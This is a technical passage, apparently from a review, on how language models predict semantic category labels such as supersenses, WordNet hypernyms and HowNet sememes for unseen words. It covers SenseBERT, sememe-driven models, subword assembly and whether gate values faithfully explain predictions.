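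### Broad categories and specific attributes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *English Out-of-Vocabulary Lexical Evaluation Task*, measured how well older methods could categorise an unfamiliar word from the text around it. They took words from Wikipedia that were absent from the training text and belonged to one of five fields: Greek mythology, locations, animals, plants and technology. The methods used word embeddings, lists of numbers learned from which words appear near each other. The best method assigned the right field to 68 percent of the words and the worst to 50 percent, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

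In a harder task, each method had five guesses per word to name specific attributes that human annotators had chosen, such as "pea" and "flower" for the plant genus *Arachis*. The scores were only 2.2 to 4.8 percent, but the printed formula divides by the number of guesses, so a perfect score would be 20 percent. A score of 4.8 percent would mean at least one correct guess for 24 percent of the words.

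The contexts also made the words' meanings unusually clear. The text for *Arachis* opens by stating that it is a genus of flowering plants, and Wang and colleagues left out medical and chemical terms because their annotators found those texts too obscure. News reports seldom define the names they mention. If the methods rarely found specific attributes even in texts that nearly define the word, a narrow label such as a nationality or a profession deserves more caution than a broad one such as person.

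### A test on unseen concepts

*Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations* (Zhang, Bouma and Bos, 2024) reports a larger, more recent test on a different kind of system, a semantic parser. A semantic parser converts a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, in which each content word becomes a WordNet concept. The standard notation for a concept is a word, a part of speech and a sense number. For example, hobby.n.01 is a pastime and hobby.n.03 is a small falcon. If a word was missing from the training data, the parser tends to copy the word and add the most common sense number, so it would label the falcon as hobby.n.01, the pastime.

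Zhang and colleagues replaced this notation with codes that give a concept's position in WordNet's hierarchy. Each character selects a branch, from the most general to the most specific. The code for beer begins with the code for brew, which begins with the code for alcoholic drink. Each code works like a series of increasingly narrow labels, so a parser can get the broad category right even when it gets the details wrong.

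Their challenge set has 500 English sentences containing 430 nouns, 128 verbs and 65 adjectives or adverbs whose meanings never occurred in the training data. They avoided first senses, so copying the word and adding "01" would fail. Each sentence gives enough context for a person to understand the word. They scored the predictions with Wu-Palmer similarity, which measures how close two concepts are in the hierarchy:

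similarity = 2 × depth of the nearest shared ancestor / (depth of concept 1 + depth of concept 2)

Identical concepts have a similarity score of 1. "Hobby" in the sense of a bird scores 0.963 with "falcon" and 0.087 with "hobby" in the sense of a pastime. Zhang and colleagues tested the standard notation, the new codes, and WordNet's own identification numbers, which they regarded as rather arbitrary.

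| Unseen concepts | Standard notation | Identification numbers | Hierarchy codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.275 | 0.391 | 0.421 |
| Verbs | 0.270 | 0.289 | 0.313 |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 0.447 | 0.410 | 0.432 |

The codes did best on nouns and verbs, and their mistakes were often sensible. For a "thrush" singing in a forest, the standard parser predicted the infection, while the parser with codes predicted a pigeon. For a woman's black "mantle", the standard parser predicted the baseball player Mickey Mantle, and the parser with codes predicted a coat.

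However, using the identification numbers gave about four fifths of the improvement on nouns. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the numbers follow some system they don't know of. Their examples fit this suspicion, since the related concepts brew and beer have nearby numbers, 107886572 and 107886849. The numbers may therefore have carried some information about categories. Or the parser may have improved mainly because it could no longer copy the word. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

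Selected examples can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues print 15 examples with nouns, and the hierarchy codes have an average score of 0.69 on them, compared with 0.421 on all 430 nouns. All 15 score above the overall average, including the prediction "restaurant" for a grand piano, which scores 0.52. By this measure, the average prediction for an unseen noun was less accurate than that one. This gap is a good reason not to estimate the sememe-driven model's accuracy from a single example, such as the Albanian prime minister.

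The parser also had much more information than the sememe-driven model. It received the whole sentence, including the unfamiliar word and everything after it. It was built on ByT5, a language model trained on a large amount of multilingual text. Words such as "thrush" and "mantle" were missing from the parser's own training data but had probably occurred many times in ByT5's. The sememe-driven model had only the words before the gap and what it had learned from one month of a newspaper.

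## What changes when a word's category is predicted beside the word?

Levine and colleagues built SenseBERT by adding a second output to BERT and training both outputs together. One output predicts a missing word and the other predicts its supersense, so either can be right when the other is wrong. The sememe-driven model instead computes every word's score from that word's labels.

### A missing word and its supersense

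To train BERT, a program picks 15 percent of the words in a passage, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and adjusts the network to predict the original words better. Unlike the sememe-driven model, BERT uses the text on both sides of each word it predicts.

For each gap, SenseBERT computes a context vector g, which has 768 numbers in the smaller "base" version. It scores every word in the vocabulary against g, as an ordinary language model does. It also has a vector for each of the 45 supersenses. It scores these against g in the same way, and a second softmax turns the scores into supersense probabilities.

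### Learning supersenses from unlabelled text

Levine and colleagues looked up each word in WordNet and listed every supersense it can have, because the training text wasn't labeled with the right ones. They left out words of up to three letters and very common function words, because WordNet lacks their main meanings. For example, its entries for "he" concern helium and Hebrew.

The supersense loss has two terms. The first is low when the allowed supersenses have a high total probability:

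L₁ = −log Σ P(s), over the allowed supersenses s

This term doesn't identify which of the allowed supersenses is right, but training on many sentences does. Levine and colleagues give the example "This bass is delicious", where "chocolate" or "pickle" could replace "bass". WordNet allows noun.food and noun.artifact for "bass", noun.food and noun.attribute for "chocolate", and noun.food and noun.state for "pickle", among others. Once the word is masked, the three sentences are identical. Only noun.food is allowed in all three, so its probability rises while the wrong labels largely cancel out.

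Early in training, the network could still settle on one allowed supersense by accident and become overconfident in it. The second term, a regulariser, discourages this by penalising a low probability for any of the n allowed supersenses:

L₂ = −(1/n) Σ log P(s), over the allowed supersenses s

The regulariser also changes what the probabilities mean. Suppose "bass", "chocolate" and "pickle" are equally common in the gap, and each has only the two supersenses named above. The first term alone is lowest when all the probability is on noun.food. The sum of both terms is lowest when about 68 percent is on noun.food and 11 percent is on each of the other three, even though the missing word is always a food. The supersense probabilities are therefore better for ranking categories than for estimating how often each one is correct.

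Words with only one supersense, such as "sword", are the clearest examples. The training program therefore gives them priority for masking until they make up 40 percent of the masked words.

### Supersenses in the input

SenseBERT also uses the supersense vectors in its input. The input for each visible word is the sum of the word's own vector, the vectors of all its allowed supersenses, and a vector for its position in the text. The input for "bass" includes the vectors for food, animal, artifact and person in every sentence, so the network has to use the context to determine which one applies.

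Levine and colleagues expected this to help with rare words. A word that appears only a few times in the training text has a poorly trained vector of its own. But if it names an animal, it shares the vector for noun.animal with every other animal word in the text.

In this way, the supersenses that WordNet assigns to the visible words around a gap can affect which word the model predicts for it. The supersense that the model predicts for the gap itself is not used.

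### Two answers from one vector

Neither set of scores is computed from the other, so deleting the supersense scores at test time would not change the word probabilities. The code that Levine and colleagues released returns the two sets as separate outputs. Deleting the supersense vectors would change the word probabilities, because those vectors are also part of the input and so affect g.

The predicted word and category can also contradict each other. Suppose g is (2, 1), the vector for "chocolate" is (1, 0) and the vector for "hammer" is (0, 1). "Chocolate" then scores 2 and "hammer" scores 1. If the vector for noun.artifact is (1, 0) and the one for noun.food is (0, 1), noun.artifact scores 2 and noun.food scores 1, so the model predicts "chocolate" as the word and a man-made object as its category. Training makes such contradictions less likely, but the calculation doesn't prevent them.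 Levine and colleagues don't report how often they occur.

A reader can check the category probability in a single prediction against the word probabilities. If words that can only be foods have a total probability of 60 percent, and all words that can be foods have a total of 80 percent, then the probability of noun.food should be between 60 and 80 percent. If it is outside this range, the two outputs are inconsistent.

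### Predicting the type before the name

A model that predicts the category first and then chooses a word within it avoids such contradictions. Parvez, Ray and colleagues built one for recipes and Java code, both of which contain many rare names, in *Building Language Models for Text with Named Entities* (2018). "Apple" occurs 720 times in their test recipes, while fruits of any kind occur 27,726 times. They sorted ingredients by hand into eight types, such as fruits, proteins and dairy. They multiplied the probability of the type by the probability of the name given the type, as in the older class-based models, but only ingredients had types.

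One network predicts the type and was trained on recipes with each ingredient's name replaced by its type. The other predicts which name of a given type to use and was trained on the original recipes.

A reader can see whether this model got the type or the name wrong. If it expects a fruit and predicts "pear" instead of "apple", the type was right. Lowering the probability of the fruit type would also lower the probability of every fruit's name, unlike in SenseBERT. The type would still be available for an ingredient outside the vocabulary, although Parvez and colleagues gave types only to the 1,224 most frequent ingredient words and left out 14,881 rarer ones.

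In a fill-in-the-blank test, the model found "apple" in 30 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for an ordinary LSTM. The perplexity on recipes fell from 20.23 to 9.67, which is puzzling because an ingredient's combined probability can't exceed the probability of its type, and the type network alone had a perplexity of 17.62 on recipes with types in place of names. The combined model would have to be far better at ordinary words such as "stir", and Parvez and colleagues don't explain why it would be. The results on code look more plausible. When the networks read from left to right, the perplexity was 12.52 for the combined model and 7.94 for types alone.

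Predicting the type first also can't settle cases where the context fits several types. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model and its Application to Unsupervised Named-Entity Recognition* (2019) gives the example "Our computer models indicate Edouard is going to", after which the next word could be a place, such as "London", or an ordinary verb, such as "quit".

### Categories used only in training

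Bai, Sordoni and colleagues (2022), in *Better Language Model with Hypernym Class Prediction*, trained a language model to predict categories for many of the rarer nouns first, and the nouns themselves later. The categories were hypernyms from WordNet. A hypernym is a broader term, as "metal" is for "iron". Early in training, "instrumentality" replaced both "torch" and "candle", and "alloy" replaced "steel". On a large collection of Wikipedia articles, they mapped 71,567 words to 3,383 categories.

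They also tried predicting the class beside the word, as SenseBERT does, and predicting the class before the word. Both made the word predictions worse:

| Training method (small transformer) | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Words only | 34.50 |
| Class beside the word, both from the last layer | 46.06 |
| Class beside the word, class from the eighth layer | 43.42 |
| Same, with classes and ordinary words in one list | 35.97 |
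| Class first, then the word | 36.32 |
| Classes early in training, then only words | 34.05 |

Bai and colleagues attribute the poor result of predicting the class first to noisy classes. They gave each word one fixed class regardless of context, so an ambiguous word often had the wrong class. In the method that worked, later training on the original text could correct such errors.

The results of Bai and colleagues show that adding a readable label can make word predictions worse. They don't show that this happens in SenseBERT, which has 45 categories instead of thousands and allows several for an ambiguous word. Levine and colleagues don't report how predicting categories affected SenseBERT's word predictions, but on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, SenseBERT scored 77.9 and a BERT trained on the same data scored 77.5.

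The successful method gives a reader no label. The finished model outputs only words and doesn't need WordNet. Someone could still compare the context vector with the old class vectors, but later training stopped adjusting the class vectors, so the resulting scores might no longer mean much.

### How much SenseBERT learns about categories

Levine and colleagues tested SenseBERT mainly on words it could see. In one task, a model must choose the right supersense for a marked word, for example whether a "battery" is a device or a group. They first froze the network's weights and trained only a simple classifier on its output vectors, using 226,036 annotated examples. They then repeated the test with fine-tuning, in which the whole network is trained too.

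| Model | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 65.1 | 79.2 |
| SenseBERT, base | 75.6 | 83.0 |
| BERT, large | 67.3 | 81.1 |
| SenseBERT, large | 79.5 | 83.7 |

With frozen weights, the base-size SenseBERT scored 10.5 points higher than the base-size BERT. It also beat the large version of BERT, which has about three times as many parameters. Some advantage was expected because SenseBERT had already been trained on the same 45 categories. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to 3.8 points, so BERT could learn most of the distinctions from annotated examples.

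The frozen test is a probe, so it shows that SenseBERT's output vectors contain more accessible information about categories, but not that the model uses that information to predict missing words.

### Words spelled from pieces

BERT and most later models use sub-word tokens. The most common method of choosing them keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. The vocabulary also contains each individual character, as *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) explains, so a model can spell any word written in those characters. There are often several ways to split a word. "Sampler" could be "sam" and "pler" or "s", "ample" and "r", although most systems always split a given word the same way.

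The pieces a model splits a word into often have nothing to do with the word's meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that Llama 2, an open model from 2023, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". It uses two pieces for "Hawaii" but four for "hawaii".

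The term "out of vocabulary" has therefore changed its meaning. For a word-level model, it meant a word that the model could not output. For a current model, it means a word with no entry of its own, which the model outputs as a series of other entries. The probability of the word, spelled this way, is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

P(northeastern) = P(n) · P(ort | n) · P(he | n, ort) · P(astern | n, ort, he)

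Adding up the probabilities of all words in a category is harder in a model that predicts words in pieces than in a word-level model, because the model would have to work through the spelling of every word. Predicting a label before the first piece would avoid this work.

### Supersenses for split words

Pieces posed a problem for SenseBERT, because WordNet has entries for words and not for fragments such as "pler" in "sampler". Levine and colleagues compared three treatments, using the base model and the fine-tuned version of the supersense task:

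| Treatment of split words during training | Vocabulary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No supersense labels | 30,000 | 81.9 |
| One label, predicted from the average of the pieces | 30,000 | 82.7 |
| No labels, but fewer split words | 60,000 | 83.0 |

For the second treatment, the training program masked all the pieces of a word together, and the model predicted the supersense from the average of the context vectors at those positions. For the third, Levine and colleagues expanded the vocabulary by 30,000 words, which added about 23 million parameters to the 110 million in BERT's base version. They used this larger vocabulary for their other experiments.

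The last two treatments differ by only 0.3 points, or about 22 of the 7,253 test examples, which is weak evidence that either is better. The first treatment already scores 2.7 points above BERT, so most of the fine-tuned model's gain doesn't depend on how it handles rare words.

The scores also cover all the test words, common and rare, and each word to be labeled was in the model's input. They therefore don't measure how well SenseBERT would label a missing word that has no entry in its vocabulary. To get such a label from the averaging version, someone would also have to guess how many pieces the word has and put that many masks in the gap.

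### How models assemble a word's meaning

More recent research suggests that models put the pieces of a familiar word back together as they process text. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took Llama 2's internal numbers at the last piece of a split word, inserted them into a new prompt, and had the model repeat the word. For 77.4 percent of the split words, the numbers from at least one layer were enough for the model to produce the whole word. Feucht and colleagues found that information about the individual pieces fades in the early layers at this same position.

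Kaplan and colleagues also used these internal numbers to give split words their own vocabulary entries, without changing the rest of the network. On Wikipedia text, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell only slightly, from 52.2 to 51.9 percent. Developers can therefore add a word to the vocabulary after training if the model already recognises it.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how a language model assembles a word from its pieces. They took words with their own entries in the vocabulary, split them artificially and compared the network's internal numbers for the split and intact versions. In Llama 2, "po" and "or" gave nearly the same result as "poor", but "err" and "or" did not closely match "error". They then took the output of attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions, at "or" in the second layer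 of the "poor" run and copied it into the "error" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, this one change moved the result an average of 53 percent of the way towards the other word.

In a second set of pairs, the words shared their first piece instead of their last. Copying the attention output had almost no effect. Copying the output of the layer's feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time, closed 53 percent of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, where the feed-forward network combines it with that piece. They found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) adds that models tend to assemble the beginning of a longer word before the whole word.

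The assembly can fail. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted sensible next words such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft". The model's top prediction for the next token matched the one for the intact word 78 percent of the time among the best-assembled fifth of the words, but 24 percent among the worst-assembled fifth.

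For a word already in the text, the last piece is therefore a good place to look for its category. A word the model hasn't written yet has no pieces to assemble, so its label still depends on the context alone. Busigin and Pinter had to exclude words without their own vocabulary entry, since these have no intact version for comparison. It is still unknown whether models assemble rare words, technical terms and names in the same two steps.

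## How far do the labels depend on the list they are drawn from?

A model can only predict labels on its list, which has 45 supersenses for SenseBERT and about 2,000 sememes for the sememe-driven model. Lexicographers wrote both lists and decided which labels apply to which words, so a label can be vague or wrong even when the model uses the context well.

### Two kinds of gap

When a word is missing from the model's vocabulary, labels such as politics and person can still help, as in the sentence about the Albanian prime minister.

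Labels can't express a distinction that their list lacks. WordNet puts all adverbs in one category, so if the missing word is "quickly" or "perhaps", SenseBERT's label can at best identify it as an adverb. In a model that computes words from labels, any finer information has to bypass the labels or be carried by a label whose name doesn't describe it. Researchers call the second problem leakage.

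HowNet's makers tried to avoid such gaps by choosing sememes that can be combined to express any meaning, but the combinations seldom single out an individual. Li and colleagues mention a Chinese character that people now know mainly from the name of the philosopher Mencius. HowNet gives it only the sememes "character" and "China". *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* and *Lexical Sememe Prediction using Dictionary Definitions by Capturing Local Semantic Correspondence* create more gaps by leaving out rare sememes and keeping 1,400, so their systems can never predict the rest. Every fixed list has gaps, though a longer one, such as the 33,000 machine-made concepts in Steerling-8B, probably has fewer.

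HowNet can also have the right labels but not link them to a particular word or sense. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Lexical Relation Mining with Structured Sememe Knowledge* that HowNet's senses for "roof" include the roof of a house but not the roof of a car, although it has a sememe for land vehicles. Many words have no entry. HowNet covers about 104,000 Chinese words, while the online encyclopedia that Li and colleagues used had over 15 million articles. New annotations can fill these gaps, but they can't add labels that are missing from the list.

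### What a flattened tree loses

HowNet arranges the sememes of each sense in a tree. The main sememe, at the root, gives the general category, and the others add detail. For "husband", the root is human, with spouse, family and male below it. Each link has a type, such as agent or location. Wang and colleagues counted 95 types in their data.

Gu and colleagues discarded the trees and treated each sense as an unordered set of sememes. In their example, Apple the brand has the sememes "computer", "bring", "able", "specific brand" and "pattern value". The tree presumably describes a branded computer that someone is able to carry. Without it, it is hard to see what "bring" and "able" have to do with Apple.

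Flattening can also make different meanings look identical. Wang and colleagues point out that "searcher" and "frisk" have the same two sememes, "human" and "look for". The tree for "searcher" has "human" at its root, with the person as the agent who looks, while the tree for "frisk" has "look for" at its root, with the person as the place where someone looks. A reader who saw only these two labels before a gap couldn't tell which word was coming. The grammar of the sentence would usually show which, but without any help from the labels.

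According to *Chinese Word Sense Embedding with SememeWSD and Synonym Set* (2022), two HowNet senses with the same sememes are supposed to have the same meaning. Without the trees, "searcher" and "frisk" have the same sememes but different meanings. The rule is only approximate even with the trees. Wang and colleagues checked pairs of words from standard test sets and found that 51.2 percent of synonym pairs had senses with identical trees, but so did 12.4 percent of the pairs that were not synonyms. For example, "priest" and "clergyman" both have the sememes human, occupation and religion, although not every member of the clergy is a priest. A set of labels may therefore fit several words even if it is predicted perfectly.

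Wang and colleagues also measured how much the trees matter in a task where a model names the relation between two words, such as synonym or opposite. The average score was 88.7 without sememes, 89.2 with unordered sets, 89.9 with trees and 90.3 with trees and link types. Most of the improvement came from adding the trees and link types, which the sememe-driven model lacks, but some of it may be due to the additional network that processes the trees. Wang and colleagues don't report a test with meaningless trees, which would help separate the two effects.

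A language model can rebuild a tree from its sememes if the word's meaning is known. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.0 out of 100 on a strict measure of whole trees when given a definition and the correct set of sememes. A missing word has no definition to give the model.

### Coarse and fine labels

A coarse label is easier to get right but gives less information. The supersense noun.artifact, for example, covers swords, keyboards and bridges. If the 13,476 entries in Gu and colleagues' vocabulary were divided evenly among 45 categories, each category would have about 300 words. A sememe in the same data covers about 22 senses on average, and readers usually see several sememes at once.

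Wang and colleagues found it harder to predict all of a word's sememes from its definition than to predict only the main one. They trained a separate classifier for each task and measured F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) with recall (the share of correct labels that the system finds). F1 was 68.9 percent for the main sememe and 60.3 percent for the full set.

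More detailed labels are not always more useful. *Multi-channel Reverse Dictionary Model* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that ranks the words that might fit a description, such as "expressway" for "a road where cars go very quickly without stopping". The system predicts labels from the description and raises the scores of words with those labels. HowNet's sememes for "expressway" are *route* and *fast*, which match "road" and "quickly".

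On dictionary definitions that were not in the training data, the median rank of the correct word was 101 without labels, 80 with sememes and 68 with word categories. On descriptions written by people, the median rank improved from 5 to 4 with either kind of label. The categories had several levels, from broad to narrow, so they were more informative than a single supersense. The sememes may have done no better than the categories on median rank because a detailed label helps only if the system predicts it correctly.

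### Do people agree on the labels?

The best evidence on agreement between annotators comes from *Towards Building a Multilingual Sememe Knowledge Base* (Qi, Chang and colleagues, 2019). More than 100 people who knew both Chinese and English chose sememes for entries in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, with at least three people annotating each entry. Their agreement averaged 0.702 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

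This figure is inflated for two reasons. Qi and colleagues first removed the entries with poor agreement, about a fifth of the original 20,000. The annotators also chose from an average of fewer than seven candidates per entry, all taken from HowNet's annotations of the same words. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they would have picked the same labels from the full list. They also didn't build trees, a task Qi and colleagues considered very hard for ordinary people.

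People without training in HowNet's system often disagree with its labels. Li and colleagues gave educated native speakers 100 words and asked them to choose one to five sememes for each from a list of 20, which included all the ones HowNet assigns to the word. The participants chose about 2.6 times as many sememes as HowNet lists. They found 57 percent of HowNet's sememes, but only 22 percent of their choices matched HowNet's. Reading an encyclopedia entry for each word helped only a little.

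Li and colleagues suspect that some of HowNet's sememes are too fine-grained. They think the sememe "fine weather", for example, could be split into "weather" and "be good". They also found predictions that differed from HowNet's labels but seemed just as good. For a word meaning a blended fabric, HowNet lists artifact, clothing and tool, while their system predicted material, clothing and tool.

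A label can therefore be reasonable even if HowNet doesn't list it, which gives Gu and colleagues some support for accepting such labels in their examples. But if people accept so many labels for a word, their approval is weak evidence that a model predicted the right ones.

### Removing a tenth of the links

Gu and colleagues tested how much their model depends on complete annotations by randomly removing 10 percent of the links between sememes and senses. On the medium network, test perplexity rose from 97.32 to 97.67, so the model kept 7.00 of its 7.35 points of improvement over the ordinary output layer. They conclude that the model is robust to slightly incomplete annotations.

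The result shows that the word predictions are robust, but the explanations may not be. "Dollar" has five sememes, so if each link has a 10 percent chance of being removed, the word has a 41 percent chance of losing at least one. If it loses the link to money, the gate for money no longer affects its score, but its probability may hardly change because the other four sememes and the word's own vector can compensate. Gu and colleagues don't report whether the leading sememes before each word stayed the same.

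Random removal is also a mild test because it spreads the damage across the whole vocabulary, whereas HowNet's real gaps are mostly in new words, names and missing senses. Wrong links could do more harm than missing ones. Gu and colleagues write that performance still depends largely on accurate annotations, but they don't report a test with wrong links.

### Predicting sememes for new words

Annotating words by hand is slow, so researchers have trained systems to suggest sememes for words that HowNet lacks. These systems differ in the information they use about each word.

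Most Chinese words combine characters that have meanings of their own. "Ironsmith", for example, combines "iron" and "craftsman". To label an unannotated word, one method in *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* finds annotated words that have the same character in the same position and suggests their sememes. Position matters because a character's usual meaning can differ by position, such as "station" at the end of a word and "stand" at the beginning.

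Li and colleagues' model writes out a word's sememes one by one. It worked better with both an encyclopedia entry and a dictionary entry than with either alone.

The system in *Lexical Sememe Prediction using Dictionary Definitions by Capturing Local Semantic Correspondence* compares every sememe with every word in a definition and keeps the highest score for each sememe. In the definition of "observatory", the sememe "investigate" matches the word "observing", and the sememe "location" matches "institution".

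Some of these studies report mean average precision, which measures how near the top of a ranking the correct sememes are. For one word with K correct sememes, it is

average precision = (1/K) Σ k / p_k

where p_k is the rank of the k-th correct sememe in the list. If a word has two sememes and the system ranks them first and fourth, the result is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The table gives the averages over all test words as percentages.

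| Information about the word | Mean average precision | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 48.3 | not reported | *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* |
| Characters and word vectors | 65.4 | not reported | same |
| Encyclopedia and dictionary text | not reported | 44.8 | Li and colleagues |
| Chinese definitions, characters and word vectors | 69.2 | 58.0 | *Lexical Sememe Prediction using Dictionary Definitions by Capturing Local Semantic Correspondence* |
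| English definitions | 62.7 | 60.3 | Wang and colleagues |

The test words and the lists of sememes differ between studies, so small differences in scores mean little. Average scores also conceal large differences between parts of speech. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on BabelNet entries, the best system had an F1 of 55.4 percent for nouns, 25.3 for verbs and 20.0 for adverbs. Nouns scored higher partly because the system used encyclopedia articles, which were available only for nouns.

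Characters are most useful for rare words. For words that occurred at most 50 times in a text of 2.7 billion words, mean average precision was 28.4 percent with word vectors alone, 46.7 with characters alone and 52.7 with both. Word vectors are based on the words that appear nearby, which can be misleading. The nearest neighbours of "clockmaker" included "Switzerland" and "Rousseau", so the sememes predicted from its vector included Europe and politics. Those predicted from its characters correctly included time and occupation. Characters can mislead too when Chinese spells a foreign word by sound. For "Oscar", the sememes predicted from the characters included place, city and capital.

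A language model that predicts a label before a gap has neither the word's spelling nor its definition, so an F1 of 60 percent in the table does not measure how often the model's labels are right.

### Using predicted sememes in later tasks

Wang and colleagues tested whether predicted sememes can replace HowNet's. They predicted sememe trees from WordNet's definitions, turned each tree into a vector and gave the vectors to a language model along with the words. The model had to classify the relation between two words or judge to what degree one is a type of the other. Across seven tests, the scores improved by an average of 1.6 percent with HowNet's trees and 1.3 percent with predicted ones. On two of the tests, the predicted trees did slightly better than HowNet's.

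Even in the HowNet condition, Wang and colleagues gave predicted trees to test words that had no entry in HowNet. There may have been many such words, but the paper doesn't report the number. The more there were, the less the comparison can show about the difference between HowNet's trees and predicted ones.

The predicted trees contained about 74 percent of HowNet's sememes for the test words. Wang and colleagues argue that the remaining differences are not all mistakes, because HowNet is inconsistent in places and a word can have more than one reasonable description. The prediction for "roof" was better than HowNet's entry. WordNet defines the roof of a car, so the system added a sense with the sememes "part", "land vehicle" and "head", which let the model identify a roof as part of a car.

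A model can benefit from labels that explain its predictions poorly. HowNet describes "success" with the sememes result and succeed, while the system predicted circumstances, succeed and human. The model still recognised "success" as the opposite of "defeat", because "defeat" has the sememe fail. The label "human" did no harm there, but someone reading the labels as an explanation could wrongly conclude that "success" refers to a person.

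## Are the labels faithful evidence of how the prediction was computed?

The label "currency" next to a prediction of "dollars" could be a reason for the prediction or just a true statement about dollars. That depends on what the label's variable does inside the model and whether the label's name fits that variable. Even if a variable named "fruit" raises the score of "apple" exactly as an explanation claims, it might respond to something other than fruit.

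### Five conditions for a faithful label

Madsen and colleagues list five conditions that a model must meet to count as interpretable by design. Three of them make up causal faithfulness, which means that the explanation correctly describes what the variable does:

- Nativeness: the variable is part of the calculation that produces the word's score.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how the score will change if someone changes the variable.
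- Validity: training has prepared the model for changes of that kind.

The other two make up semantic faithfulness, which concerns the names:

- Interpretation: the name and description accurately describe what the variable encodes.
- Coverage: the variables together account for at least a fixed share of the prediction, and the explanation states how much is left over.

Agreement has a precise form:

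|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Both changes are in a word's score before the softmax, and ξ is the acceptable error. Suppose that, according to an explanation, "currency" added 2 to the score of "dollars". If setting the variable to zero lowers the score by 1.9, the error is 0.1. If the score doesn't change, the error is 2 and the explanation is wrong.

Validity matters because a network produces an output for any numbers it is given. If an edit produces values far from those that occurred in training, the output may only reflect how the network extrapolates. For concepts, Madsen and colleagues therefore accept edits that keep the variable within its normal range.

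The conditions use two numbers, the accepted error and the required share, to specify the degrees of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed. They also limit interpretation to judging whether a name fits a set of texts or words, which people can do even though they can't see the calculation.

Madsen and colleagues hold that a model that adds up the contributions of its concepts has nativeness and perfect agreement by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious about such designs. The sememe-driven model has a similar guarantee, and the model is simple enough that we can check what the guarantee does not cover.

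### What each sememe adds to a word's score

The sememe-driven model's gates meet the condition of nativeness, because the model computes every sense's score from gated terms. Agreement is also exact. Closing a gate at the last step subtracts the product of the gate's value, the normalisation constant and the bilinear score from the score of each sense with that sememe, and leaves all other senses' scores unchanged.

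The comparison between two senses is also exact:

log (P(s) / P(s′)) = score(s) − score(s′)

For a word with several senses, like "apple", the model also adds up the probabilities of those senses, so the word's probability no longer splits into one term per sememe.

Gu and colleagues list the sememes with the largest gates rather than showing these contributions, and a gate is only one factor in a contribution. The table uses invented numbers for the five sememes of "dollar" to show how much the order by gate can differ from the order by contribution.

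| Sememe | Gate | Bilinear score | Contribution (gate × score ÷ 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| commerce | 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 |
| finance | 0.8 | 1 | 0.16 |
| unit | 0.7 | 2 | 0.28 |
| money | 0.6 | 4 | 0.48 |
| US | 0.5 | 5 | 0.50 |

Here the three largest gates contribute 0.62 of a total score of 1.60, and money and US contribute the rest. In the real example, money and US were the two sememes of "dollar" missing from the top five. The model may still have relied on them heavily, but a reader couldn't tell that from a list ranked by gate. The ranking is even more misleading for a sememe with a negative bilinear score.

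The real list for "dollar" also included "amount" and "proper name", which HowNet doesn't attach to the word. These gates can't change the score of "dollar", only the scores of other words, which then take a larger or smaller share of the probability. In the orchard example, "pear" has no computer sememe, but raising the computer gate from 0.1 to 0.9 would still lower its probability from 0.26 to 0.14, because the scores of "apple" and "keyboard" would rise. If most of the bilinear scores it multiplied were positive, the open gate for "amount" therefore probably made "dollar" slightly less likely, though a reader would naturally take it as a reason for predicting "dollar".

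The context vector also enters every bilinear score directly and brings in information that the labels don't describe. "Pear" and the fruit sense of "apple" share a gate, so only these scores separate them. The labels can help explain why the model expected a fruit, but not why it preferred one fruit to another with the same sememes, even though every score consists of sememe terms.

### What the size of a gate means

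The gate and bilinear score affect the prediction only through their product, so halving both gates in the orchard example and doubling every bilinear score would leave all the word probabilities unchanged.

The design limits this freedom somewhat. Doubling the basis matrices doubles the bilinear scores for every sememe at once. A single sememe's scores can't be rescaled arbitrarily, because its mixing weights must be positive and add up to 1.

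The sigmoid makes it hard to halve a gate in every context. The sum inside the sigmoid has to fall by 2.40 to lower a gate from 0.9 to 0.45, but by only 0.75 to lower it from 0.1 to 0.05. Changing the gate's bias shifts the sum by the same amount in every context, so it can't do both. For gates that stay near 0, lowering the bias by about 0.69 comes close to halving them in every context. Increasing a gate is also limited, because no gate can exceed 1.

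These limits keep gate values from being arbitrary but don't make them reliable probabilities. Comparing one gate's values across sentences is safer than comparing two gates in the same sentence, because the two gates may have different scales.

A closed gate is also easy to misread. A sememe with a gate near 0 doesn't count against a word; Gu and colleagues describe it as an expert that gives no useful information. The table shows the effect in the orchard example.

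| Word | Original gates | Fruit gate closed | Both gates closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| pear | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| keyboard | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

With the "fruit" gate closed, "apple" still ranks first, with a probability of 0.51. It would have half the probability even with both gates closed, because it has two of the four senses. In a vocabulary of thousands of words, others would have positive scores and would probably overtake it. Still, someone who reads "fruit, 0.9" as the reason for "apple" would expect the word's probability to drop sharply when the gate closes, and in this example it doesn't.

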